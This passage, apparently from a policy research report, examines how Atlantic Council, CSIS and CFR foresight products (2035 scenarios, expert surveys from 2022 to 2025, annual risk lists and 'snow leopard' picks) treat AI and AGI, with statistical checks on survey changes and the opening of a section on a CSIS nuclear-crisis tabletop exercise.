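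| "China ascendant" | US withdrawal and China's economic recovery | Implied at most: surveillance | No change | None, or passing mention |
| *China Stalls* | Economic slowdown and a shrinking population | Implied: autonomous systems | No change | Passing mention, implied only |
| *U.S. Global Leadership Falters* | US retreat from international commitments | None | No change | None |
| *Trust Fails* | Technology's effect on trust | Implied in the essay, named in three comments | Trust still weakens, but a collapse is much less likely | Main cause, close to a driver |

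### AGI, human control and AI companies

None of the six scenarios includes artificial general intelligence, and none of the CSIS commentators raises it. The gap is notable for the Atlantic Council because its survey report a year later features human-level AI prominently.

People don't lose control of an AI system in any of the stories either. The cult's AI helps the cult, and the disinformation algorithms serve whoever runs them. When Alterman writes that these algorithms can operate "with relative autonomy," he means that they need little supervision, not that they pursue their own aims. The dangers in both sets of stories come from people who misuse technology and, in "Climate of fear," also from the resources that technology consumes.

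AI contributes to research only in the smallpox plot, where people lead the work and use AI to improve it. None of the scenarios covers what would happen if the same tools sped up medicine or materials science, and none has AI systems helping to develop better AI systems.

AI companies have a slightly larger role. Governments in "The reluctant international order" consult them after the smallpox scare, and big technology firms become formal members of the new agency. But the firms in the 2035 scenarios have less influence than those in Whyte's cyber scenario of 2019. They attend meetings, build data centers and invest in nuclear energy, but no company changes the course of events by withholding a model from a government or racing a competitor to build a more powerful one.

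### Would readers be prepared for an AI-driven world?

These omissions would leave people who use the scenarios to prepare for 2035 unprepared for a world shaped mainly by AI, which is a fair criticism by the institutions' own standards. Engelke and colleagues want their scenarios to make readers consider worlds they do not expect, and CSIS wants to help readers recognize warning signs of profound change. But none of the six scenarios describes signs that, for example, one country's lead in AI is beginning to upset the balance of power.

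The existing scenarios could also be misleading in a way the removal test cannot detect, because the test only assesses AI that is already in a text. It helps to reverse the test by adding highly capable AI to each scenario and checking whether the ending still holds.

AI could weaken the argument of *China Stalls*, which depends on a shrinking workforce. A country with as many dependents as workers has a strong incentive to automate, and if AI could do much of the missing work, the population figures would be a poorer guide to China's economic strength. If AI sped up growth in the United States, it could also ease the budget pressure behind the American retreat, although it might not change voters' minds about foreign commitments. An American lead in AI could prevent the outcome in "China ascendant," while a Chinese lead could bring it about sooner. AI is less likely to change "Climate of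 fear," because much of the warming in 2035 will come from past emissions.

AI is not the only large risk without a scenario of its own. In the Atlantic Council's 2024 survey, published in the same edition as the scenarios, 40 percent of the experts who responded expected another world war by 2035, yet none of the three scenarios includes one. Such omissions are understandable, since three scenarios cannot cover every possibility, and Engelke and colleagues acknowledge that "myriad" others could emerge.

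A more principled defense comes from Peter Engelke's introduction to the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2023*. He argues that making sense of a complex world requires people to "emphasize the connections across diverse phenomena," which he considers characteristic of foresight as a field. In the first edition, a year earlier, he warned more sharply against "overly specialized interpretation of events and trends." Engelke was explaining the series in general, not answering a complaint about AI, but he later co-wrote the 2035 scenarios, so his argument is a reasonable guide to their design.

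On this view, scenarios should include AI where it interacts with other problems. In the smallpox plot, for example, AI makes a biological threat worse, the threat leads rival governments to cooperate, and their cooperation gives technology companies a formal role in an international body. A scenario devoted to AI models and the companies that build them could easily have missed that chain of events. Readers also learn that, in a more AI-driven world, governments may need private companies as members of the institutions that oversee dangerous technology.

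This partly answers the objection, because it explains why foresight generalists might not want to write a scenario that is only about AI. But a scenario about an AI-driven world would not have to be narrow. The climate change scenario also covers elections, migration, border policy, energy and geoengineering, and an AI scenario could have covered work, war, science and government in the same way. Whyte had already built a scenario around AI for the Council in 2019.

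Engelke's principle also counts against some choices in the scenarios. If the connections between fields are what matter, a story about Chinese technological power needs some account of AI, and a story about a world full of AI needs to show effects beyond AI's electricity use. Neither addition would have required a fourth scenario. "China ascendant," for example, could have explained whether China caught up with American AI, overtook it, or became the leading power despite falling behind in AI.

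## The Atlantic Council's expert surveys, 2022 to 2025

The Atlantic Council's 2035 scenarios leave out artificial general intelligence (AGI), yet most of the experts it surveys expect AGI by about that time. In the 2022 survey, 58 percent agreed that AGI would exist by 2033, and in the 2025 survey, 58 percent expected it by 2036. The Council defined AGI differently in the two surveys, so the matching figures do not mean that opinion was unchanged.

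Respondents have also been more hopeful than worried about AI's effect on the world, but the share who see job loss from technology as the main threat to prosperity more than doubled between 2024 and 2025. In its survey reports, the Council never examines whether people who expect AGI also expect the future to differ in other ways, such as a greater risk of war or a stronger China.

### Who answered

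Each autumn the Atlantic Council surveys people it describes as strategists and foresight practitioners. It recruited the 2024 respondents from its own global networks and did much the same in 2025. Its reports do not give the number of people it invited, so readers cannot calculate a response rate or judge whether people with strong views were more likely to reply.

The number of respondents grew from 167 in 2022 to 288 in 2023, 357 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. US citizens made up 60 percent of respondents in 2022 and 2023, just under 55 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025. About three-quarters of respondents were men in 2022. The Atlantic Council promised that year to correct the imbalance, but the proportion was about the same in 2025. The share of respondents over fifty rose from roughly 60 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2023 and about 75 percent in 2025.

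Some countries that matter a great deal to AI are almost absent from the surveys. The 2022 respondents included no citizens of China, India or Japan. The 447 respondents in 2025 included one Chinese citizen, four Indians and two Japanese, compared with 231 Americans.

Respondents work in business, universities, nonprofits, government and consulting. The Council sorts them by type of employer, so its figures do not show how many know much about AI. The surveys therefore give a reasonable picture of what the Council's network thinks about the technology, but they are a poor basis for predicting when AGI will arrive.

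### What the Council asked about AI

AI takes up a small part of the questionnaire. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2024* lists 21 questions from the 2023 survey, several with many parts, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, Ukraine, the United Nations and extreme poverty. One of the 21 asked respondents to rate a set of technologies, including AI.

The table gives the AI results from the four reports. Quotation marks show the Council's wording, and a dash means the report on that year's survey has no figure.

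| Question | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AGI exist by 2033, "as in computers and machines exhibiting human-like intelligence and creativity"? | 58% agree | — | — | — |
| Will the world have AGI by 2036, meaning an AI system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task"? | — | — | — | 58% yes |
| Will AI, "on balance," have "a negative or positive impact on global affairs" over the next ten years? | — | 51% positive, 38% negative | 58% positive, 29% negative | 56% positive, 32% negative |
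| Is the "single biggest threat to global prosperity" in the next ten years "job losses and economic disruption due to advancements in technology such as AI"? | — | — | 6% chose this threat | 14% chose this threat |

The wording on AI's impact comes from the 2023 questionnaire, and the Council's later reports paraphrase it closely. The wording on job losses comes from the report on the 2025 survey. Respondents chose that threat from several options, and it covers technologies other than AI.

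The Council also asks which field will see the greatest expansion of global cooperation over the next ten years, and one of the choices, "technology governance," relates indirectly to AI. About 14 percent of respondents chose it in 2022 and again in 2023, and 20 percent did in 2025. It moved up the ranking mostly because the share choosing climate change fell from 49 percent in 2023 to 19 percent in 2025.

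### Expectations of AGI

In the Atlantic Council's 2022 survey, 58 percent of respondents agreed that AGI would exist by 2033, 15 percent strongly and 43 percent somewhat. Another 31 percent disagreed and 11 percent did not know. These figures are in an appendix. The main text gives only a range of 57 to 68 percent covering AGI, fully self-driving vehicles and commercial quantum computers.

The 57 percent at the bottom of the range is probably the same result, rounded differently. If 21 of the 141 people who answered the question strongly agreed and 60 somewhat agreed, the shares would be 14.9 and 42.6 percent. These round to 15 and 43, which add up to 58, but the combined share is 57.4 percent, which rounds to 57.

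AGI was the least expected of the three technologies, behind quantum computers at 62 percent and self-driving vehicles at 68 percent. Still, far more respondents expected AGI than the 35 percent who thought global greenhouse gas emissions would have peaked by 2033. The survey took place in the same season as ChatGPT's release, so most respondents already expected AGI before the surge of investment and publicity that followed.

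A majority can agree with a forecast without thinking it highly probable. Someone who somewhat agrees that AGI will exist by 2033 might put the chance at 55 percent or at 80 percent. Most of those who agreed in 2022 agreed only somewhat, which suggests that many thought AGI by 2033 was more likely than not but few were confident of it.

By 2025 the Council had made its definition of AGI more demanding. The earlier definition required only a resemblance to human intelligence and creativity, so a generous reader could say that a chatbot that writes decent poems already meets it. The 2025 definition requires a system to match or exceed people across any task. An AI in 2033 might write good novels and hold a convincing conversation but take far longer than a child to learn a new board game. Many respondents would count it as AGI under the earlier definition, but few would under the 2025 one.

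The two results are hard to compare because the respondents were largely different people, almost three times as many answered in the later year, and the deadline had moved from 2033 to 2036. Otherwise, a steady 58 percent under a stricter definition would suggest that expectations had risen. Even with identical wording, the difference between two random samples of these sizes would have a standard error of about 4.8 points, so a real change of several points could easily have gone unnoticed.

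Aylward, Engelke and colleagues gave no figure for AGI in their accounts of the 2023 survey (*Welcome to 2034*, 2024) or the 2024 survey. The 2023 questionnaire repeated the question that had included AGI in 2022, which asks for agreement with statements about likely conditions in ten years' time, so an AGI statement may have been among them. But when Aylward and colleagues reported the 2025 results, they compared the other AI answers with the previous year's and gave no earlier figure for AGI. Perhaps the Council had dropped the item, or had worded it too differently to compare. It is unclear from the reports which, and the 2022 and 2025 results alone can't show what happened in between.

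### Views of AI's effect on the world

Respondents have been more optimistic than pessimistic about AI each time the Council has reported on its expected effect. In 2023, 51 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on global affairs over the next ten years, and 38 percent expected a negative one. Aylward and colleagues noted that these results followed a year of public speculation about superintelligent machines escaping human control. The same respondents were much more pessimistic about social media, which 81 percent expected to do harm.

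The share of experts with a positive view of AI rose to 58 percent in 2024, while 29 percent had a negative view. The positive share then slipped to 56 percent and the negative share grew to 32 percent. The Atlantic Council noted that the experts it surveyed remain more hopeful about AI than the American public. It also suggested that views of AI could sour as they did for social media, which many people welcomed fifteen or twenty years ago.

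These answers show whether respondents expect AI's effect on the world to be positive or negative, but little about how large they expect it to be. Somebody who expects AI to be a useful office tool and somebody who expects it to end poverty would both choose a positive answer. The 2023 questionnaire included both "somewhat" and "very" positive, which would help separate the two, but Aylward and colleagues combined these answers in their report. Respondents who foresee both great medical advances and a small chance of catastrophe also have to reduce them to a single rating.

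The 2023 results varied by age, with the dividing line at about fifty.

| Group in the 2023 survey | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Over fifty | 56% | 33% |
| Under fifty | 39% | 52% |
| Men | 53% | 36% |
| Women | 44% | 44% |

The 17-point age difference in positive answers is too large to dismiss as chance. About a third of the respondents, roughly 95 people, were fifty or younger, so the difference has a standard error of about 6 points. People in the private sector were also much more positive about AI than others. The report does not separate these overlapping groups, so occupation or gender could explain part of the apparent effect of age.

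Aylward and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the split but said the data did not establish either. Younger people grew up with digital technology and may see its dangers more clearly. They also tend to hold more junior positions and may worry more that automation will take their jobs. Their answers on cooperation are consistent with greater concern. Among respondents under fifty, 24 percent expected cooperation to grow most in technology governance, compared with 9 percent of older respondents.

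The survey's skew matters more because answers differed by age. If half the 2023 respondents had been under fifty and each age group had answered as it did, about 47 percent would have been positive and 43 percent negative, reducing the optimists' lead from 13 points to about 5.

The age gap could also affect comparisons over time. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of respondents over fifty rose by about 9 points. If older respondents were still 17 points more likely to expect a positive effect, that rise would have added about 1.5 points to the positive total even if no one had changed their mind. The Council's later reports do not break down views of AI by age, so it is unclear whether the gap lasted.

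### Job losses as a threat to prosperity

The largest recent change in the AI results concerns work. In 2024, 6 percent of respondents (about 21 people) considered job losses and disruption from technology such as AI the biggest threat to global prosperity. In 2025, 14 percent (about 63 people) did.

Job losses are still behind war between major powers, which 30 percent named in 2025, but only 3 points behind climate change, which 17 percent named. In a survey of this size, job losses and climate change could be level. Job losses also overtook protectionism, which fell from 14 to 5 percent despite a year of sharp American tariff increases.

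Technology moved up the list of threats, but the rise may exaggerate how much anxiety about AI grew, because respondents could choose only one threat. The share choosing climate change roughly halved between 2024 and 2025, and respondents who no longer chose it had to choose something else. Some of them may have been just as worried about jobs in 2024 but more worried about the climate.

Respondents who chose unemployment as the most likely threat to prosperity could also expect AI to be good for the world overall. Most of those who expected AI to be harmful did not choose unemployment, since 32 percent of respondents foresaw a negative effect and only 14 percent chose that threat.

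### How much of the change could be chance

The Council states in the heading of its 2025 AI finding that concerns about the technology's impact are mounting. The evidence of growing concern is strong for jobs but weak for AI's overall effect.

A rough check is to treat each survey as a random sample and calculate how much the results would vary by luck alone. The usual measure is the standard error. Changes smaller than about two standard errors are common even when opinion has not moved. For the fall in positive answers from 58 percent of 357 people to 56 percent of 447, it is:

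√(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 357 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 447) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The fall itself was 2 points, well within the range of chance.

The Atlantic Council also emphasized that the gap between positive and negative answers had narrowed from 29 to 24 points. The gap is noisier than either of its parts, because a person who switches from positive to negative changes it twice. To calculate its standard error, count each positive answer as +1, each negative answer as −1 and everything else as 0. The variance for one respondent is then the sum of the two shares minus the square of the gap:

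√((0.87 − 0.29²) ÷ 357 + (0.88 − 0.24²) ÷ 447) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 points.

The same method as for the positive answers gives the other two rows of the table.

| Change from 2024 to 2025 | Size | Standard error | Size divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect positive, 58% to 56% | −2 points | 3.5 points | 0.6 |
| AI's effect negative, 29% to 32% | +3 points | 3.3 points | 0.9 |
| Gap between positive and negative, 29 to 24 points | −5 points | 6.4 points | 0.8 |
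| Job losses as the top threat, 6% to 14% | +8 points | 2.1 points | 3.9 |

Only the rise in worry about jobs stands out. The improvement in views of AI between 2023 and 2024 is better supported than the later decline. The gap widened by 16 points, with a standard error of about 7, so the change just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

However, these are not random samples. The Council asks people it already knows, and those who reply one year may differ from those who replied the year before, which the standard error doesn't account for. Some people probably answered in both years, which would also make the formula inexact. If some skipped the AI questions, as 26 of the 167 respondents did with AGI in 2022, the true errors are slightly larger. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for taking a change seriously.

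New respondents alone can't easily explain the rise on jobs, though. The 2025 group had 90 more people than the 2024 group. If the other 357 had answered exactly as the 2024 group did, about 46 percent of those 90 would have had to name job losses as the top threat to bring the total to 14 percent, which seems unlikely. Either opinion changed or the mix of respondents changed much more than the published figures on age, gender and nationality suggest.

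### AI's place among the headline findings

The Council presents each survey as its "ten biggest findings." AI's position among them has changed a good deal.

In 2022, the Atlantic Council mentioned AGI under its ninth finding, on the dangers democracies face. It discussed nationalism, populism and social media first, then AGI alongside quantum computers and self-driving vehicles. It said all three technologies would raise questions about work, safety, security and government, and advised democracies to regulate them according to their own values.

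In 2023, AI appeared again in the ninth finding, which this time was half about AI and half about social media. In 2024, none of the ten findings covered AI. The Atlantic Council's report on that year's survey mentioned it only in the introduction, as an example of optimism in a gloomy set of results. The headlines were about world war, nuclear weapons, alliances and the decline of democracy.

The fourth finding in the 2025 edition was devoted to AI, after findings on China, NATO and Russia's war in Ukraine. The Council added a comment from one of its technology specialists, who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. Elsewhere in the edition, the Council's experts put survey questions to AI chatbots.

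The change in how the ten findings treat AI is better evidence about the Council's writers, who choose the findings, than about the people they surveyed. It does not show that respondents thought AI was steadily becoming more important, and the writers do not claim to list the findings in order of importance. Respondents were more positive about AI in 2024, when it had no finding, than in 2023, when it shared one. In 2022, a majority expected AGI, but the writers gave that result only part of a sentence, whereas a very similar result in 2025 got a headline. This suggests that AGI had become a mainstream foreign policy subject in the meantime.

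### AGI and the rest of the future

The survey data already contain part of what is needed to tell whether respondents see AI as a driver of other changes. The Council could compare respondents who expect AGI with those who do not and check whether their answers differ on war, growth or the balance between the United States and China. If the answers were the same, AGI would look like a separate development in respondents' forecasts. Large differences would suggest that respondents think AI could affect these other outcomes, but would not prove it, since the two groups might also differ in other ways.

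The Council often compares respondents who hold different expectations. Among those in the 2024 survey who expected both a world split into Chinese and American blocs and a formal alliance of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, 62 percent also expected a world war, compared with 33 percent of everyone else. In 2025, Aylward and colleagues found that respondents who expected a "democratic depression" had much less faith in international institutions than those who expected a revival of democracy. None of the four reports makes such a comparison for AGI.

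The reason cannot be a lack of respondents. In the 2025 survey, about 260 people expected AGI, and nearly 190 did not or were unsure. Both groups are much larger than the roughly 80 respondents from the Global South, whose views received a separate finding.

The published totals can't replace the missing comparison. For example, 58 percent of respondents expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, and the same share expected AGI. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16 percent must have expected both, because the two shares add up to 116 percent, and as many as 58 percent could have. Depending on the true figure, anywhere from a minority to all of the respondents who expected AGI also expected China to lead.

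The survey question closest to the AI race is about leadership in technological innovation. In 2025, 47 percent of respondents expected the United States to lead and 44 percent expected China to. A year earlier, 58 percent expected the United States to be dominant, but the Council had asked a different question, about the areas in which American dominance would continue. The results do not show whether respondents were thinking of AI or another technology, such as batteries.

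The report on the 2025 survey connects AI to economic power in one passage, a commentary by Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin of the Council's GeoEconomics Center. They argue that most respondents were probably wrong to expect China to overtake the United States. Their case rests mostly on China's property slump, ageing population and slower growth. They add that most of the world's AI investment goes to the United States, which they credit with leading the development of the century's most important technology. This implies that AI could affect which country comes out ahead, but the Council did not test whether respondents who expect AGI share that view.

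### The surveys and the 2035 scenarios

The 2022 survey contrasts most sharply with the Council's own scenarios. Most respondents expected AGI by 2033, but none of the three scenarios, which are set in 2035, includes it. The scenarios came out two years after the first survey results, and Engelke, who co-wrote them, also helped write the reports on all four surveys. He and his colleagues therefore knew about the forecast when they wrote the scenarios.

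Scenario writers often choose unlikely futures on purpose, so the scenarios did not have to follow the majority view in the survey. They departed from it on other subjects as well. In "Climate of fear," emissions peak in the late 2020s, although most respondents in 2022 and 2023 did not expect a peak within the following decade.

Even so, the scenarios include geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, but leave out AGI, which more respondents to the 2022 survey had expected. About 39 percent of those respondents expected large-scale geoengineering by 2033, though when the Council asked the following year, just over half expected it by 2034. In "Climate of fear," governments and private groups are already experimenting with geoengineering, and politicians argue over whether to try it at full scale. A single scenario with AGI would have let readers explore an outcome that most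 of the Council's experts had called likely.

The 2025 survey came too late to inform these scenarios, and the Council has not yet published a narrative of the world its latest respondents expect.

### A survey with AI as an axis

In 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), another American think tank, took a different approach by asking foreign policy experts how frontier AI capabilities would be distributed by 2035 and how they would be governed. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports that the experts disagreed about nearly everything but shared a belief that nobody is ready to govern the systems that could be coming.

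CFR used those two uncertainties as the axes for four possible futures. The main report, Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, plots the experts' answers on the same axes, so readers can see how opinion spreads across the four futures. The structure resembles the one Whyte used for the Atlantic Council's cyber scenarios in 2019, but CFR applied it to the global order and asked hundreds of people where they thought the world was heading.

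AI is therefore a driver in CFR's design. The Atlantic Council's respondents can agree that AGI will arrive and rate AI as good or bad, but the questionnaire doesn't let them say that the shape of the international order depends on who has the best AI systems. Foreign policy generalists can evidently answer such a question, so the Atlantic Council could ask it even if its network lacks AI specialists.

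CFR's approach also has a drawback. It chose AI as the subject before surveying anyone, so AI's central place in the four worlds reflects the survey's design, not a ranking by its respondents. The Atlantic Council's broader questionnaire allows some ranking. When its experts had to name one threat to prosperity in 2025, about twice as many chose war between major powers as chose job losses from technology.

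## Annual risk lists, essay collections and scans for overlooked developments

The Atlantic Council's surveys look ten years ahead, but the editions titled 2022 to 2024 also included a list of risks and opportunities for the coming year. Of the 39 entries on the 2023 and 2024 lists, one is about AI. It is listed as an opportunity for 2024 and concerns the spread of AI into everyday products, not what the most advanced systems might do.

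AI is a little more prominent among the snow leopards, the Atlantic Council's picks of overlooked developments. It is the main subject of two of the eighteen in the editions titled 2023, 2024 and 2036.

| Edition | Entries in the one-year list | Entries about AI | Snow leopards | Snow leopards about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2036 | No list | — | 6 | 1 |

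### How the Council made its lists

The Atlantic Council used a different method each year. Former analysts at the US National Intelligence Council wrote its list *The top twelve global risks and opportunities for 2022*. They took a US perspective, ranked the scenarios by importance and gave each a probability.

In late 2022, the heads of the Council's sixteen programs and centers met to review the past year and forecast the next. On December 23, the Atlantic Council (2022) announced the resulting twelve risks and eleven opportunities for 2023. Nine of the sixteen contributed one of each, five contributed only a risk (a few shared an entry), and two contributed only an opportunity.

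Each scenario again had a probability, with "medium" meaning even odds. Some of the heads also gave percentages. John Herbst of the Eurasia Center put the chance that the United States and its allies would give up on Ukraine at under 10 percent, and the chance that Vladimir Putin would lose power at up to 25 percent. Josh Lipsky, who works on economics, saw a roughly 15 percent chance that countries would speed up their move away from the dollar.

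A year later, Engelke and the Silicon Valley forecaster Saffo wrote the whole list themselves. *The top risks and opportunities for 2024* names eight risks and eight opportunities. The two reviewed past trends, asked the Council's experts what they were watching, and considered how political, economic, technological and other forces might interact. They kept the probability scale but dropped the ranking, so AI's position as second among the opportunities has no significance.

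### Why AI is missing from the 2023 list

None of the 23 entries for 2023 mentions AI. The Council announced the list about three weeks after ChatGPT's release, so its program heads had little time to take ChatGPT into account. But AI was already well known in 2022, and most respondents to that autumn's survey expected AGI within about ten years.

Three of the entries are about technology policy. Graham Brookie, head of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, warned that the internet could split in two, with one part built for government control and surveillance, though he considered a complete split unlikely in 2023. Lloyd Whitman of the GeoTech Center wrote the other two, one on an opportunity and one on a risk. The opportunity was to reform US visa rules so that more foreign science and engineering graduates could stay. The risk was that American technology policy toward China would divide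 the United States from Europe, because European companies might have to choose between the American and Chinese markets. He argued that export controls could also backfire by cutting the revenue that American firms spend on research. Whitman discussed semiconductors but not AI, although AI figured in Washington's recent chip restrictions.

The way the Council collected entries for the 2023 edition made such an omission likely. Half of the sixteen heads ran programs on a region or country, and nearly all of them wrote about their own field. The head of the Turkey program, for example, suggested that Turkey could become a guarantor of Black Sea security. Only Brookie and Whitman ran technology programs, and neither program was solely about AI.

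The absence of AI from the list shows that none of the sixteen panelists put it first, but they could still have thought it important. If all sixteen had considered AI the second most important risk of the year, after a risk from their own field, the list would still have had no entry on it. A subject that fifteen of them considered minor could get an entry if it was the sixteenth person's first choice.

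### The 2024 entry on AI

The AI entry for 2024, "AI goes mainstream—and spreads everywhere," appeared on January 17 of that year. Engelke and Saffo wrote that predicting anything in such a fast-moving field was "a mug's game," then listed some developments they thought readers could count on. Every scenario on the list has a probability label from low to high, but this one is worded as if it were nearly certain. AI "will" go mainstream and chatbots "will" become ubiquitous. By contrast, the Ukrainian breakthrough described in another entry depends on both enough Western weapons arriving on time and new tactics from Ukraine's commanders.

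Most of the AI forecasts were for 2024 itself, so it is possible to check them.

| Forecast | What happened in 2024 |
|---|---|
| AI goes mainstream | ChatGPT went from about 100 million weekly users in late 2023 to 300 million by December 2024. |
| Companies build AI into everyday devices, and new kinds of device appear | Apple added AI features to the iPhone. Humane's AI Pin, a wearable assistant, sold badly and was off the market by early 2025. |
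| Chatbots displace traditional search | Google kept about nine-tenths of the search engine market and put AI-written answers above its own results. |
| AI plays a major disruptive role in elections | Campaigns and foreign governments used AI, mostly for familiar kinds of deception. |

The general forecast was right, but the details were mixed. The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because "mainstream" has no threshold. Engelke and Saffo's entry on the High Seas Treaty, an agreement to protect marine life in international waters, is much easier to judge. The treaty needed sixty ratifications to take effect, and the sixtieth came in September 2025, too late for the 2024 list.

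The election forecast is the hardest to score. Four days after the list came out, thousands of New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Misleading calls to voters are not new, but AI made these cheap and convincing. In October, Dean Jackson and Meghan Conroy reported a similar pattern in an article featured in the Atlantic Council's *The Big Story*, with experts increasingly agreeing that AI's main short-term effect on elections would be to make existing threats more common and easier to carry out. That effect is real, but "major disruptive role" seems too strong a description of it.

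Engelke and Saffo look well beyond 2024 when they cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI "will" increase global economic output by 7 percent over ten years. The title of the Goldman article, as given in the footnoted edition, uses "could." Spread evenly, the increase is about 0.7 percent a year. That would be a very large gain from a single technology, but it would not change the ranking of the major economies unless one country received most of it.

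### Adoption or frontier systems?

The 2024 entry is almost entirely about general adoption. The closest it comes to forecasting capabilities is the expectation of "dramatically more capable robots." Engelke and Saffo did not discuss what the best language models would be able to do by December, who would build them or whether anyone could control them. A reader of the entry would have expected more chatbots in 2024, but not a new kind of model such as o1, which OpenAI released that September. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering, and it did much better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming.

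Engelke and Saffo also treated AI largely in isolation. The AI entry links AI to elections, but none of the other fifteen entries mentions AI, not even the one on the year's elections, which lists online disinformation among the pressures on democracy. This is odd, given Engelke's emphasis on connections between fields. In the terms used for the scenarios, AI is one trend in a list here, spreading regardless of what happens in Ukraine, Taiwan or the Middle East.

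Engelke and Saffo listed AI among the opportunities, although they called its implications "equally fascinating and terrifying." Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, put AI fourth on its list of risks for the same year. Its entry, *Ungoverned AI*, warns that breakthroughs were moving much faster than efforts to govern them. It predicts that governments would agree only on rules that all of them could accept and that technology companies did not see as a threat to their business. Testing of foundation models, the large models on which many other products depend, would therefore be patchy, and governments would not agree on how to treat open-source AI. A general risk list for 2024 could thus cover both advanced systems and the question of who controls them in a single entry.

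### The one-year horizon

Any list for a single year favors sudden events over slow ones. Imagine a forecaster who sees a 60 percent chance that some AI development will transform the world economy within ten years. If the chance is the same each year, the probability for any one year is:

1 − (1 − 0.6)^(1/10) ≈ 0.09, or 9 percent.

On the Council's scale this would be a "low" probability, although the forecaster thinks the development is more likely than not to happen within the decade. Low-probability scenarios could still make the list. Several did in 2023, and Engelke and Saffo say such scenarios are no less significant than the others. But an author with one or two places to fill may well prefer a war or an election due this year.

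The change from no AI entries in 2023 to one in 2024 is also weak evidence of a change in outlook, because the authors changed too. Sixteen program heads, each with their own field to cover, wrote the 2023 list, and two generalists, one of them from Silicon Valley, wrote the 2024 list. Either the new authors or ChatGPT's success, the obvious explanation, could have produced an AI entry without the other. The record ends in 2024, because the Council included no one-year list in the 2025 or 2036 edition.

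The same caution applies to *Global Forecast*, a series of essay collections in which CSIS scholars discuss the year ahead. The number of AI essays in a volume would depend on whom CSIS employed as well as what the editors thought important. CSIS had more people who could write such an essay after it opened its AI center in 2023, so the number could have risen even if the editors' view of AI had stayed the same.

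### AI among the snow leopards

The snow leopards have a longer horizon than the annual lists, but their definition makes it hard for AI to qualify. In *Six 'snow leopards' to watch for in 2022*, Engelke defined a snow leopard as "a known but underappreciated—perhaps even forgotten—phenomenon." By 2024, AI was neither underappreciated nor forgotten. That year's six were a new race to the South Pole, climate shocks to shipping lanes, super-reflective white paint, long-range precision weapons, the island nation of Palau and cheaper desalination. The Atlantic Council's *Six 'snow leopards' to watch for in 2024* says people overlook things partly because a high-profile threat tends to eclipse others. An AI snow leopard therefore has to be about an aspect of AI that most people are not discussing, and both AI snow leopards are.

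The first is "The tightening regulation of algorithms," which Danielle Miller of the Scowcroft Center wrote for the 2023 edition. Her main concern is recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see on social media and search engines. These can spread extremist conspiracy theories, but most users barely notice them. Miller described several attempts at regulation:

- The White House published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022.
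- Members of Congress proposed making social media platforms liable if certain content they amplified led to violence offline.
- A Chinese law allowed users to turn off algorithmic recommendations.
- The European Union was still negotiating its AI Act.
- New York City had limited the use of AI in hiring and promotion.

She also saw several obstacles. Technology companies would resist, and some laws might not survive in court. Policymakers often lack a clear definition of an algorithm. It is also hard to hold anyone accountable, because proving that a recommendation caused someone's behavior is difficult.

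Miller was right that regulation would tighten, as the EU agreed on its AI Act a year later. Her suggestion that further breakthroughs might come below the national level also looks right, since Colorado and California have both passed AI laws. But her article is about systems that sort content or help make decisions about people, and it does not discuss general-purpose models, which the final EU act also regulates.

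The second AI item is "The cultural erasure driven by AI," in the Atlantic Council's *Six 'snow leopards' to watch for in the decade ahead*, from the 2036 edition. It concerns cultures that are missing from the data AI models learn from. A language or tradition with few written records online has little influence on a model's answers. If people then use those answers in textbooks and on websites, later models will learn from material in which the tradition is even rarer. This problem affects frontier AI, because the most capable models also depend on what people have recorded. It is a side effect of wide use and would not require AI to become much more powerful.

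Two other items in that edition may involve AI without being about it. One is on neurotechnology that could read people's minds. Devices that record brain activity can use language models to turn unclear signals into likely words. The other is on technology companies that alter the course of conflicts, which Engelke sums up in the introduction as "private firms going to war." Such firms can sell AI to an army, but they can also affect a war by providing satellite links or cloud computing.

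The Council's younger staff chose the snow leopards in both editions, and the two AI items among them are about harm. The only AI entry on the annual lists came from two senior fellows, who considered it an opportunity. This difference matches the 2023 survey, in which respondents under fifty were much more worried about AI than older ones, but with only three short texts, it could be a coincidence.

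## Exercises and tests that use AI models

Exercises and tests can surprise the people who run them, whereas scenarios and risk lists reflect their writers' own judgments about how much AI matters. In a CSIS exercise about a nuclear crisis, most of the players' choices did not measurably depend on how much they knew about a rival's AI, although players who knew little hit back harder once the fighting had spread. CSIS later tested AI models' foreign policy advice and found that some recommended force much more often than others. The Atlantic Council gave chatbots its survey questions and asked its technology specialists whether AI could forecast world affairs. The specialists doubted it, but within months AI systems were matching some of the best human forecasters.

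### A nuclear crisis and a rival's AI

In a tabletop exercise, participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two such exercises, which the Futures Lab ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security.

The players made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power. Its ally, Orange State, has a maritime dispute with Purple State, which also has nuclear weapons. CSIS invented the countries so that players would be less likely to act on their existing views of the United States and China. The crisis had three rounds:

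1. Tension rises between Purple and Orange. Each player picks three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, graded from 1 to 6 by how much they escalate the crisis.
2. Purple fires about 40 cruise missiles at an Orange airfield and naval base, and half get through. They kill up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players choose a military response and decide which part of Purple's "battle network" to attack: its sensors, communications, data processing, decision systems or weapons.
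3. Purple strikes targets across both countries, including Green's early-warning radars, and threatens to use nuclear weapons. Players choose a military response again.

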